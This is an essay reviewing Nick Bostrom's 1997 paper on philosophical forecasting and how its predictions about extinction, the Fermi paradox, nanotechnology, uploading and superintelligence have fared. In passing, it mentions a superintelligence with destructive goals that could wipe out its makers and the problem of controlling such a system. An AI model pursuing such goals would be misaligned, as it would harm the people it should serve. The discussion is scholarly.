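# Nick Bostrom's 1997 essay "Predictions from Philosophy?" and how its forecasts have fared

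## The essay and its case that philosophers should make predictions

Nick Bostrom's *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997) is an essay about what philosophers could contribute to forecasting the future of technology. Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, wrote it as a doctoral student at the London School of Economics and subtitled it "How philosophers could make themselves useful". He proposes a kind of philosophy that aims to make predictions, and spends most of the essay trying this out on human extinction, the apparent absence of extraterrestrial civilisations, nanotechnology, machine intelligence and the copying of human minds into computers.

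Bostrom put the essay online on 9 April 1997 and revised it on 21 October 1997 and 19 September 1998. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a printed version, without the question mark in the title, in volume 7 of *Coloquia Manilana* (1999). The text on his website is the 1998 revision. Parts of it must have been written after April 1997, because Bostrom mentions a conference from that summer, cites work from 1998, and at one point refers to "the first version of this paper". The essay's claims can therefore be dated to 1997–98, but not always to the spring of 1997.

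In 1997 Bostrom also founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce. Transhumanists hold that people can and should use technology to overcome their biological limits, and the essay closes with an introduction to the movement. Bostrom moved in two circles, and he thanks members of both in the acknowledgements: the philosophers Derek Parfit, Nancy Cartwright and John Leslie, along with the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and Robin Hanson, who invented a betting scheme discussed below.

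Three terms recur throughout. A superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field, including science, general wisdom and social skill. Uploading means scanning a brain and running a simulation of it on a computer. Molecular nanotechnology, which Bostrom calls strong nanotechnology, is Drexler's hypothetical method of manufacturing with machines that place atoms precisely.

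Bostrom returned to machine intelligence in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), the bestseller that made him widely known. He argues that a superintelligence could gain decisive power over the future, and that people need to work out how to control it or give it good goals before anyone builds one.

### The missing polymath

Some problems, including threats to the survival of intelligent life, involve many sciences at once. Bostrom writes that specialists tend to regard such problems as too difficult, so politicians and the popular press take them up, or nobody does. Consulting more experts does not solve this, because a policy-maker must still judge which expert's contribution is relevant to the decision. Bostrom thinks nobody can do that without a sound grasp of the basic principles of every discipline involved. He wants a "generalised scientist", or polymath, to take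 on the job.

Bostrom concedes the objection that science has grown too large for anyone to master and that amateurs do not advance modern physics. His polymath would leave physics to the physicists and study how particular laws and facts bear on the long-run goals of a society or of the species. Polymaths could also divide the work among themselves, more by problem than by subject. They would not have to settle what the goals should be, since they can state their conclusions conditionally (if you want A, do X; if you want B, do Y). Bostrom guesses that much of the understanding we need is the same whichever goals we adopt.

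He gives three reasons for recruiting polymaths from philosophy, and they are not equally good. One is that philosophers have historically been free to pursue whatever interested them. Many philosophers believe this freedom allowed one science after another to develop within philosophy before separating from it, and technological forecasting could be next. Bostrom adds that if universities have room for a philosophy of religion and a philosophy of art, they can hardly reject this field as too subjective. This seems a fair argument for letting philosophers try, but it gives no reason to expect them to succeed.

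Philosophers' training in analysis and in clarifying concepts comes closer to a reason for them to make predictions. But Bostrom says that philosophers who do not understand how science works in practice must learn. This is a demanding condition, since by his account a philosopher would have to study such things as the oxygen level of the early atmosphere before writing usefully about why we see no extraterrestrials.

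The remaining reason is that some classical problems of philosophy have empirical consequences. The doomsday argument, a puzzle about probability, infers from our place in the order of human births that early extinction is more probable than we thought. Whether a person survives uploading is a question about personal identity, and the answer people come to believe will affect how many of them agree to the procedure. Philosophers have knowledge about such questions that engineers lack, but they have not settled them. Bostrom reports that nearly everyone rejects the doomsday argument and that each critic has a different account of where it fails, so a forecast that rests on it is equally open to dispute.

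Bostrom tells readers who would leave these matters to science fiction that the claim we can know nothing about them is "a philosophical proposition too" and needs an argument like any other. He adds that people will base very consequential decisions on guesses about the future whether they admit it or not, so anyone who thinks there is a better way to guess than by evidence and argument bears the burden of proof.

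Both replies work against someone who claims that nothing can be known, but they are much weaker against a sceptic who claims only that people who forecast AI have a poor record, because that is an empirical claim that can be checked.

Bostrom endorses one way of keeping such a record, Hanson's proposal for "Idea Futures", which he calls "simple but brilliant". People would bet on disputed scientific and technological questions and on future events, and the odds would give policy-makers a consensus estimate of the probabilities. Bostrom presents this market as a way to improve society's collective thinking and does not connect it with the polymath, although it would provide the measure of accuracy that the polymath most lacks.

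Forecasting platforms have since tried something similar. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, and the same questions ran in parallel on another platform, Hypermind. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of the 111 questions had resolved by June 2023. The results give useful feedback on near-term milestones, but they don't cover the essay's largest questions, such as whether humanity will die out, and nobody could collect on a bet that it will.

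### The record of people who predict AI

Psychologists who study expert judgment have found that its quality depends more on the task than on the expert. People judge well when the task repeats, they can break the problem into parts and they soon learn whether they were right, but badly when the event is unique and they never get feedback. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) compared these findings with the task of predicting a date for human-level AI and found only one clearly favourable feature, which is that people expect some errors.

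Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 dated predictions from a database going back to 1950. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. About a third of the predictions they classed as expert put AI 16 to 25 years away. The non-expert predictions followed almost the same pattern, as did 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. They concluded that experts add nothing on this question.

That conclusion rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public dataset had no column for experts. The column used for the comparison apparently recorded how a person had arrived at a prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the entries. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. The comparison had counted the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec as both experts and non-experts, and Bostrom as an expert.

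Predictions of when AI will arrive differ by the forecaster's occupation. In the breakdown that Armstrong supplied for AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, 54% of predictions by researchers who work specifically on general AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Those closest to the work may know more, but it is equally possible that people who expect AI soon choose to work on it. The breakdown covers few predictions, and it measures optimism rather than accuracy.

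*Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, notes for readers of Bostrom's book, summarises Luke Muehlhauser's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to the summary, extrapolating from hardware probably fails because software is a bottleneck and advances unevenly. One should therefore not be confident that human-level AI will take less than thirty years, or that it will take more than a hundred. This uncertainty about dates does not justify ignoring the subject.

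None of this concerns philosophers in particular. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) is the closest thing to a test of their predictions. It examines five well-known AI predictions, two of them by philosophers.

Their first case is the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The organisers, who included some of the best-qualified people alive, thought ten men could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. It took most of a lifetime to build machines that do these things.

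The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, attacked AI research in *Alchemy and AI* (1965). He predicted that optimism about the field would fade, and named the obstacles: the ambiguity of language, the importance of context, and the unconscious processing by which people recognise objects. Armstrong and colleagues judge that he was often right, and for the right reasons. But he went too far when he suggested that digital computers might be near their limit and that no direct progress could be made towards building intelligent ones. Chess programs and translation software were already evidence against this by 2014, and today's language models have refuted it, since they run on digital computers and routinely deal with ambiguity and context.

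John Searle's Chinese room (1980) is a thought experiment meant to show that a program could behave exactly like someone who understands Chinese without understanding any of it. It puts no limit on what machines can do, so it seems to imply no predictions. But Armstrong and colleagues derived some from the intuitions behind it. One, which proved correct, was that the symbol-manipulating programs of Searle's day lacked something important and would not succeed.

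Armstrong and colleagues conclude that philosophers' "meta-analytical skills" can contribute useful ideas to AI. This gives Bostrom's proposal some support, but not much. The two cases were chosen because they are famous, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. Dreyfus also had the easier side of the argument, since in a young field it is safer to predict that a deadline will be missed than that it will be met. They also stress that a sensible reader in 1965 had good reason to dismiss him, because he was an outsider contradicting the specialists, and such outsiders are usually wrong. His case shows that a philosopher can predict better than the experts, but not how to identify that philosopher in advance.

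Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* polled four groups in 2012 and 2013. The group drawn from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI gave a somewhat later median date for human-level machine intelligence than the respondents as a whole. This difference reveals little about philosophers, because the conference's speakers were a fairly even mixture of philosophers, computer scientists and others, according to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*.

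A better defence of the 1997 method depends on the kind of prediction being made. Armstrong and colleagues separate dates from conditional scenarios, plans, and general claims about the difficulties that an approach to AI will meet. Most of the evidence of poor performance concerns dates. Dreyfus's successful predictions were largely about difficulties, and Bostrom's essay also consists mostly of conditional or general claims, such as those about what could motivate a machine able to rewire itself. He gives a date for superintelligence in one sentence and presents it as his opinion. The research on forecasting is a strong reason to distrust that date, but only a weak reason to distrust the rest of the essay.

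Some evidence also suggests that setting out one's premises is useful. Nine volunteers assessed the predictions for 2009 that Kurzweil had made a decade earlier and rated 42% of them true or weakly true, which Armstrong and colleagues consider impressive for such specific claims. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned himself put the figure at 102 out of 108. Armstrong and colleagues infer that his model, which extends exponential trends in computing, deserves more trust than his judgment. Bostrom's arguments are seldom models in that sense, but in the best of them he numbers his assumptions and asks which one is false, so a critic can attack the weak one without weighing Bostrom's authority.

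No method can give a date for an idea that nobody has had yet. Armstrong and colleagues contrasted "grind", where effort brings fairly predictable progress, with "insight". Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was then unsolved, and they asked how anyone would predict when it would be solved. Forecasters disagreed about whether AI itself needed grind or insight.

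People who dismissed AI were also making a forecast, and it did badly. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), recalls thinking that people who staked their careers on AI were making a bad bet, and admits that their choice turned out better than he had ever imagined. His examples include a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, so he is drawing on people who succeeded. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* concludes that predictions about AI are less reliable than many other kinds but potentially still fairly informative, which is probably the right overall verdict.

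### Philosophy with a deadline

By 2014 Bostrom had changed his mind about which philosophy was worth doing. In the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline", he argues that the value of a discovery is the value of having the information earlier than we otherwise would. If minds much better at philosophy than ours may exist before long, solving an eternal question today gives the world the answer only a few decades early. Philosophers could therefore leave some of the eternal questions to wiser successors, and meanwhile work on making such successors more likely to exist.

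In this chapter Bostrom still wants polymaths who will cross the boundaries between disciplines to look for considerations that could overturn a whole strategy, though he concedes that there is no established method for finding these considerations. His choice of problems has changed. In 1997 he welcomed work on consciousness and personal identity as part of forecasting and thought that the connection might add to its prestige. By the book's standard, a philosopher should first ask whether anyone needs the answer before superintelligence arrives, and much traditional work would fail that test. The problem Bostrom treats as urgent in the book is whether people can program a superintelligence to be good. In the essay, this was one of more than twenty questions, a few lines away from whether a superintelligence would take an interest in art and religion.

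This advice depends on a forecast that superintelligence has a fair chance of arriving soon enough to be worth waiting for. Bostrom does not need an exact date, but if superintelligence were a thousand years away, leaving metaphysics to the machines would only be an excuse for not doing it.

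## The essay's arguments about extinction, nanotechnology and uploading

### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument, conceived by the astrophysicist Brandon Carter and developed by the philosopher John Leslie, is the essay's clearest case of a philosophical problem that yields a forecast. Bostrom introduces it with two urns, one holding ten balls and the other a million, each numbered from 1 upwards. You do not know which urn is which. You draw a ball at random from the left urn and it is number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so the result is 100,000 times as likely if the left urn is the small one. If the two possibilities were equally likely before the draw, Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, now gives a probability of 0.99999 that the left urn holds ten balls.

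Now replace the balls with people in order of birth. Bostrom puts your rank at about sixty billion and compares a total of 100 billion humans with a total of many trillions. To make the sum definite, let the larger total be 100 trillion. If you may treat yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, your rank is a thousand times more probable on the smaller total. Someone who began with even odds should therefore give the smaller total a probability of about 0.999. Someone who began by giving it only 1% should raise that to about 0.91:

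(0.01 × 1,000) / (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.91

"Soon" here could mean in about three centuries, which is how long the remaining forty billion people would take to be born at today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year. The argument increases whatever estimate of the risk of extinction a person has already formed from wars, diseases and dangerous inventions, but it doesn't identify a cause of extinction. Bostrom (2009) reports that Leslie put the chance of humanity failing to survive the next five centuries at 30%, partly because of the doomsday argument.

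Bostrom argues that your birth rank shifts the odds because it is more probable on one hypothesis than on the other, not simply because it is improbable. This is his reply to the objection that everybody must have some rank, and that any particular rank is improbable if a great many people live. If you had discovered that your rank was five trillion, that would have ruled out the smaller total.

Bostrom once thought he could explain why the doomsday argument failed, but in the essay he is no longer certain and leaves the matter open. In *The doomsday argument*, Bostrom (2008) wrote that philosophers had examined it intensely without finding a simple or trivial flaw.

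In a footnote, Bostrom says the doomsday argument gives a separate prediction for each class of beings we choose to count, and that we might include superintelligent computers if we would not regard their replacing us as a disaster. Suppose machines replace humanity and go on to number in the trillions. Counting only humans makes that future more probable, because few humans will have lived, while counting the machines as well makes it less probable, because the total is enormous. The same birth rank therefore supports opposite conclusions about whether machines will succeed us, and the urn example does not settle which beings to count.

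The main objection to the argument is that it starts from the wrong odds. According to the self-indication assumption, your existence is itself a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist, in proportion to their number. In the example with even odds, a total of 100 trillion people is a thousand times larger than a total of 100 billion, so your existence shifts the odds to 1,000 to 1 in favour of the larger total. Your birth rank then shifts them by 1,000 to 1 the other way, which makes them even again. The same cancellation happens for any populations, because the assumption multiplies each hypothesis's weight by its population N and the birth rank multiplies it by 1/N, which leaves the original estimate.

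Bostrom was already resisting this assumption while he revised the essay. In a 1998 mailing-list post, *Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?*, he defended the claim that the assumption would make an infinite universe certain as long as one is possible. His book *Anthropic Bias* (2002) contains a better-known counterexample. Physicists have two equally good theories of the cosmos, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run an experiment to decide between them when a "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times more likely. Bostrom and Ćirković defended this counterexample against the physicist Ken Olum in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* (2003).

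Olum accepted that the philosopher would be right if the theories were equally likely at the start, but suggested that we should perhaps give very large universes a low initial probability. Bostrom and Ćirković replied with a case in which both theories describe a cosmos of the same size and differ only in how densely observers populate it. The philosopher bets on the denser theory and loses when an experiment favors the other one. Because the experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of misleading, he still gives the other theory odds of only about one in a million and bets against it again.

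This is a strong objection to the self-indication assumption, but it does not rescue the doomsday argument. A person who does not know their birth rank can still apply the self-indication assumption, and then nothing cancels the extra weight it gives to crowded worlds. Monton (2002) argued in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank* that the doomsday argument does not need the rank either, in which case the two effects would cancel again. Bradley (2005) defended Bostrom in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, arguing that Monton's attempt fails.

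Bostrom himself rejects both. In the theory he developed in *Anthropic Bias*, the reference class, meaning the observers you should compare yourself with, can change with your situation from moment to moment. He and Ćirković write that the doomsday argument then depends on assumptions about that class that one is free to reject, and arguably should. This position is reasonable, but it makes the argument of little use to a forecaster. Anyone who wants a number from it must first choose a reference class, and the number will depend largely on that choice.

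### The Great Filter and life on Mars

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked why we see no sign of anyone else in a galaxy with so many stars. Robin Hanson gave the name "Great Filter" to whatever stops nearly all planets from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. Bostrom puts the number of habitable planets in our galaxy at about ten billion, so the filter must be severe. He asks whether humanity has already passed it.

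He approaches this through Mars. In 1996 NASA had announced traces of life in a Martian meteorite, though by 1998 new analyses suggested that chemistry alone might have produced them. Bostrom asks what would follow if life really had begun there independently. It would then surely have begun on a great many other planets too. He adds four assumptions, which he calls problematic:

1. Primitive life has a significant chance of evolving into something as technologically capable as present humanity.
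2. A civilisation at our level that prospers for a few hundred more years will probably learn to build von Neumann probes, machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment.
3. With such probes a civilisation can colonise space cheaply, perhaps at a tenth of the speed of light, and there is a significant chance that it will.
4. If a wave of colonisation had crossed the Earth's path, we would have noticed.

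Together with independent life on Mars, these imply that we would almost certainly have seen another civilisation. We have not, so Bostrom puts the probability that at least one of the four is false above 0.99. If intelligence hardly ever evolves from simple life, we have been lucky and are already past the obstacle, but if civilisations nearly always destroy themselves before they can build probes, it is still ahead.

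Bostrom then looks for the weak assumption. He thinks the last step from ape-like ancestors to civilised humans was probably easy, because it took only about two million years. Earlier steps are harder to judge. Animal life diversified very late in the Earth's history, which might mean that the step was improbable, or only that it had to wait until the oceans held enough oxygen. He thinks it would be extraordinary if none of billions of civilisations ever launched a probe to colonise space, unless superintelligent advisers everywhere decided against it. He leans towards the view that the improbable step lies in evolution, or in the origin of life if the Martian evidence proves illusory.

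In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) concluded from this that finding no life on Mars would be good news: "Dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit." Finding complex life would be worse than finding simple life, because each stage that Martian life had reached would be one fewer place in our past where the filter could be. Bostrom gives two signs that a step was highly improbable: it happened only once, and it took a very long time after its preconditions were in place. The origin of life may qualify, and so does the change from simple cells to cells with a nucleus, which took some 1.8 billion years.

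Bostrom also argues that a future filter would have to destroy nearly every advanced civilisation, so it would most plausibly be a technology that they all discover. An asteroid would not qualify, because some civilisations would escape. Superintelligence with destructive goals is on his list of possible catastrophes, but it is a poor candidate for the filter because it could colonise space itself after destroying its makers.

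Our existence is no evidence that life is common, because observers always find themselves on a planet where intelligent life arose, however rare such planets are. This bias doesn't apply to Mars, so discovering that life arose independently there would be strong evidence that life is common.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argued that our failure to detect alien civilisations should not be surprising. (Drexler's ideas about nanotechnology had worried Bostrom in 1997.) People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying single best guesses for star formation, habitable planets, the origin of life and so on. Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with using single guesses through an example with nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to its average, 0.1, gives one civilisation per billion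 stars, or about a hundred in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and makes an empty galaxy almost impossible. Drawing each factor at random from its full range gives an empty galaxy about 21% of the time, because a few low values are enough to make the product tiny.

In the real calculation, uncertainty about the origin of life alone covers some 200 orders of magnitude. Before accounting for the lack of any sign of alien life, Sandberg and colleagues found a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Accounting for it raises the first figure to between 53% and 99.6% and the second to between 39% and 85%, depending on what we assume we would have seen if others existed. It also sharply lowers the estimate of how often life begins, but barely changes the estimate of how long civilisations last. They conclude that pessimism about human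 survival based on the Fermi paradox is unfounded.

This is a convincing answer to anyone who infers our extinction from the empty sky alone. In a way it also supports Bostrom's claim about Mars, because the reassurance comes from our ignorance about how life begins. Sandberg and colleagues say that their conclusion could change if the uncertainty about past steps shrank below seven orders of magnitude. Finding life that arose independently on Mars would remove much of that uncertainty, but not all of it. They also count later steps, such as the development of a genetic system capable of producing complex life, and a very simple Martian microbe might never have taken those.

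Newer evidence of possible life on Mars is suggestive but inconclusive. *NASA Says Mars Rover Discovered Potential Biosignature Last Year* (2025), a release from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reports that the Perseverance rover found spots in a mudstone that contain two iron minerals, vivianite and greigite. On Earth, vivianite often occurs around decaying organic matter, and some microbes produce greigite. Heat or acid could also have formed the minerals, but the rocks show no sign of either. The mission's project scientist called non-biological explanations less likely but did not rule them out.

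In June 2026, further rover data confirmed large carbon-based molecules in the same formation (Thompson, 2026, *NASA Mars rover finds record-breaking trove of organic molecules*). These too could come from life or from ordinary chemistry, and Inyama (2026), in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock*, notes that only samples returned to Earth can settle the question. That is unlikely to happen soon, because NASA's changing priorities have left the search for life uncertain, according to Grossman (2026) in *NASA seems to be backing away from hunting for life on Mars*. The journalist Nadia Drake, in *Has NASA already found life on Mars?* (2026), recalls that every earlier claim of Martian life has failed under closer inspection, though some of the scientists she describes now think their field has been too cautious. Even if a fossil were confirmed, Bostrom's argument would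 still require scientists to show that Martian life began separately and did not travel between the planets on a meteorite.

### Nanotechnology as prospect and danger

Bostrom discusses nanotechnology as a reason to doubt that civilisations like ours live long enough to build probes. He thought that molecular nanotechnology might be available within a few decades. Preliminary studies, above all Drexler's, indicated that it was compatible with known physics. The remaining problem was bootstrapping, since it is hard to build the first atomically precise machines without atomically precise tools. Bostrom cited two signs of progress, the IBM logo that researchers had spelled out in 35 xenon atoms and a new atom laser at MIT.

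Bostrom regards nanotechnology as very dangerous because the ability to make almost anything cheaply includes the ability to make weapons. One risk is an accident in which self-copying machines convert the biosphere into more of themselves, a scenario known as grey goo. He thinks military use is a greater threat. Terrorists or deranged individuals might deliberately exterminate humanity, though major nations would be unlikely to, and rival states could destroy each other in a confrontation like the cold war. He finds it slightly paradoxical that nanotechnology could soon let us build von Neumann probes but might also lead practically every civilisation that invents it to destroy itself first.

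Bostrom expects nanotechnology and superintelligence each to lead to the other. A superintelligence could work out how to build the first nanomachines. Nanotechnology could be used to build replicas of the best human brains from faster materials, so that they run several orders of magnitude faster, and extra neurons could then be added. Bostrom admits in a footnote that this is very oversimplified, because the outside world would seem to move a million times more slowly to a mind running a million times faster.

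Each half of this claim omits a difficulty. Copying a brain requires detailed knowledge of its structure, which a machine that can place atoms does not supply. A superintelligence could design an assembler, but it would also need laboratories and time for experiments, since Bostrom himself says the obstacle was the lack of tools.

As of 2026, nobody has built an assembler of the kind Drexler proposed. Researchers can move single atoms with scanning probes and fold strands of DNA into designed shapes, but neither technique amounts to general-purpose manufacturing. Artificial intelligence has advanced a long way on ordinary chips, without the help Bostrom thought nanotechnology might give it. Whether AI will speed up nanotechnology remains an open question.

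### Uploading, identity and simulated worlds

In what Bostrom calls destructive uploading, the scan destroys the original brain and leaves only the simulation. This raises the old questions of whether the simulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. Bostrom thinks philosophers can turn these questions into forecasts. If the questions have correct answers that people can reach by thinking hard enough, as many specialists believe, then informed opinion should tend towards those answers, both here and in any alien societies. Opinion will influence how many people agree to upload and whether they let computers gradually replace humanity. They will be less willing to allow this replacement if they believe that computers cannot be conscious.

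Such beliefs will plausibly matter, and the question of machine consciousness would matter even if nobody ever uploaded. But it is doubtful that knowing the truth about these questions would tell us what people will believe. Philosophers have argued about personal identity for centuries without agreeing, and a forecaster would find it simpler to ask people whether they would upload than to work out whether they should. Bostrom's own reasoning about space also weakens the prediction. He argues that one civilisation willing to launch a probe is enough to fill the galaxy. Likewise, a small minority who did not fear uploading could copy themselves many times, and the majority's opinion would then affect the future less than he supposes.

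Nobody has emulated a whole mammal brain, and emulating a human one is still far off. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, and in 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The essay puts the human brain at about 70 billion neurons, half a million times as many as the fly's. Researchers have run simplified simulations based on the fly's wiring, but a wiring diagram leaves out much that an emulation would need, including how connections change as an animal learns.

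If a computer can run a mind, it might also run a world full of minds. Bostrom asks whether our universe might be a simulation in another one, but warns that this is "very wild speculation". He knows of no good reason why anyone would create it, and wonders why the "hacker-gods" would have left in suffering and the trimming of toenails. He does see possible evidence in the regularity of our world. Programmers with unlimited computing power might simulate every sort of world, including countless worlds like ours except that a table flies into the air in 1958. Almost all observers would then live in irregular worlds, so the fact that we live in a regular one suggests that such programmers do not exist or that their power has limits.

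This passage is a forerunner of Bostrom's *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), but lacks the step that made the later paper famous. In 2003 he argued that at least one of three things is very probably true: almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none of those that could do so choose to, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. He reasoned that if many such simulations exist, simulated people far outnumber the originals. Like the doomsday argument, this involves locating yourself within a population of observers, and the first possibility is a Great Filter ahead of us.

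### The Technology Postulate

Bostrom sums up his technological expectations in his Technology Postulate, which states that if civilisation continues, several of the following will be feasible within 70 years: superhuman intelligence, constant happiness, unlimited lifespan, uploading into a virtual reality, the start of galactic colonisation, and Drexler's nanotechnology. He calls it a hypothesis that anyone can test by waiting 70 years.

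The deadline falls in 2067 or 2068, depending on whether one counts from the essay's first or last version, so about two-fifths of the time has passed. None of the six technologies is feasible yet, though machine intelligence has come much closer than the rest. The test may be less simple than Bostrom suggests, because he does not say how many technologies count as "several" and predicts only that they will be feasible. If nobody has built one by the deadline, people could still dispute whether anyone could have.

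The six are also not independent. A superintelligence might develop most of the others, as Bostrom expected it to develop nanotechnology, whereas longer or happier lives would do little to bring about superintelligence. Slow progress in nanotechnology and brain emulation since 1997 is therefore weaker evidence against the postulate than it looks, because most of the six could still arrive late and together if superintelligence comes in time.

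## When and how superintelligence would arrive: the forecasts of 1997 and 2014 and the record

The Technology Postulate allows 70 years, but Bostrom saw a "more than 50% chance that superintelligence will be created within 40 years", and possibly much sooner. The 40 years end in April 2037 or September 2038, depending on the version of the essay. The postulate is about what will be feasible, while this forecast is also about what people will build.

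The essay supports this forecast with a single paragraph. Bostrom states Moore's law as a doubling of processor speed about every 18 months. The law had held for a remarkably long time, and the newest machines were slightly ahead of it. But he thought extrapolations beyond 15 years were very uncertain, because computers would by then need a new type of technology. The law therefore supports the forecast only up to about 2012, and the other 25 years need a different argument. He was most interested in building neural networks directly in parallel hardware. These networks are webs of simple units that learn by adjusting the connections between them.

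Bostrom named three projects. Cog was an American robot with limbs and camera eyes. Its builders hoped it would soon mimic the non-linguistic behaviour of a two-year-old. PSYCHE, in Europe, aimed to model as many of the brain's modules as possible. CAM-Brain, led by Hugo de Garis in Japan, was meant to produce an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. Neither Cog nor CAM-Brain came close to its goal. MIT retired Cog in the early 2000s, and de Garis moved to a Belgian laboratory that went bankrupt in 2001.

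The projects set these targets, and Bostrom reported them with a warning that many hard problems remained. He himself claimed that the pursuit of superintelligence was "closing in". The projects were poor evidence for that, because the advances that mattered came from elsewhere more than a decade later.

### How much computing a brain needs

Bostrom made a fuller case in a companion paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He estimates how many operations per second a computer would need to match a human brain, and then asks when supercomputers will be that fast. His upper estimate simulates every neuron individually:

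10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

Bostrom rounded this to 10¹⁷. The lower estimate, 10¹⁴, comes from Hans Moravec, who compared the retina with robot vision programs that detect edges, as the retina does, and scaled the result up to the whole brain. His estimate is a thousand times smaller because such a program reproduces what a group of neurons achieves without simulating each one. Bostrom saw no reason to think the rest of the brain was more efficient than the retina. But he conceded that engineers might learn to take these short cuts only after they had built a complete artificial brain without them.

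The fastest computer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Reaching 10¹⁴ takes about six doublings, which Bostrom dated to 2004 if a doubling takes 12 months and 2008 if it takes 18. For the upper estimate, he gave 2015 and 2024. Those dates follow from the unrounded figure, which is about 17 doublings away. The rounded figure would give dates a year or two earlier.

Supercomputers kept to this schedule. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. America's Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018, and Japan's Fugaku passed the unrounded figure in 2020. Between the end of 1997 and Summit, the record doubled about every 15 months, the midpoint of his range. Much of the gain came from linking more processors in larger, more expensive machines, which fits his emphasis on parallel computing. He had expected AI researchers to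 get such power up to ten years after the record-holders. AI companies reached the upper figure sooner than that and were already training models on comparable clusters of chips in the early 2020s.

This part of the forecast did well, but it only covers when computers would reach a given speed. Nobody has established that either figure is the speed a mind requires. A Swiss project announced in 2005 planned to simulate neurons in much finer detail, and Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain that way would take 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, about a hundred times his upper estimate.

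He also used the hardware figures to explain why AI had stagnated in the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers then used machines that performed about a million operations per second, which he compared to the brain of an insect, so their failure was no evidence about what faster machines could do. Later events support his explanation, because some of the methods that succeeded after 2012 were already known in the 1980s but needed far more computing power to work well. Hardware may not have been the only obstacle, however.

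### The route AI took

For the software, Bostrom dismissed entering facts and rules by hand, which one American project had pursued for over a decade, and argued for machines that learn as a child does. He thought the brain probably relies on very few learning rules, perhaps two or three, and that evolution had built little detailed knowledge into the cortex. When experimenters rerouted visual signals to the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, that region learned to respond to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. If one kind of tissue can learn such different tasks, engineers may need to copy only a general learning method and a rough initial structure.

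He expected neuroscience to supply both, and offered "a wild guess" of about fifteen years, or 2012. He doubted that backpropagation, the standard method of training artificial neural networks, would be enough. Backpropagation measures the error in a network's output and works backwards, adjusting each connection according to how much it contributed to the error. Bostrom wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. It also needed a correct answer for every output, and he could not see where such detailed feedback would come from outside specialised tasks.

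AI developed in the opposite way on both points. In 2012 a network called AlexNet, with about 650,000 neurons trained by backpropagation, won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Today's language models have billions of adjustable connections, and their developers still train them by backpropagation. Feedback turned out to be plentiful, because a language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and the text supplies the correct answer. Most of the experience came from what people had already written, rather than from the cameras, microphones and robot limbs Bostrom had imagined.

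AlexNet appeared in the year Bostrom had guessed, but only by coincidence, since it owed little to new discoveries about the brain. His more general prediction was much better. He expected a simple learning method, a great deal of data and enough hardware to achieve what hand-written rules could not, and they did. He also suspected that the brain's basic learning rule would need to be supplemented with learning from reward. Developers have since added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration on several measures around the release of "reasoning" models in 2024. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, so the speed-up may be smaller elsewhere.

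AI researchers did not clearly foresee the route either. In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom asked respondents which approaches would contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let them choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48%. Neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%.

### Bostrom's later dates

According to its abstract, the companion paper outlines the case for superhuman AI "within the first third of the next century". Many readers took this for a prediction, but Bostrom explained in a 2008 postscript that one could also make a case against it. Overall, he put the chance of superintelligence arriving by 2033 at less than 50%.

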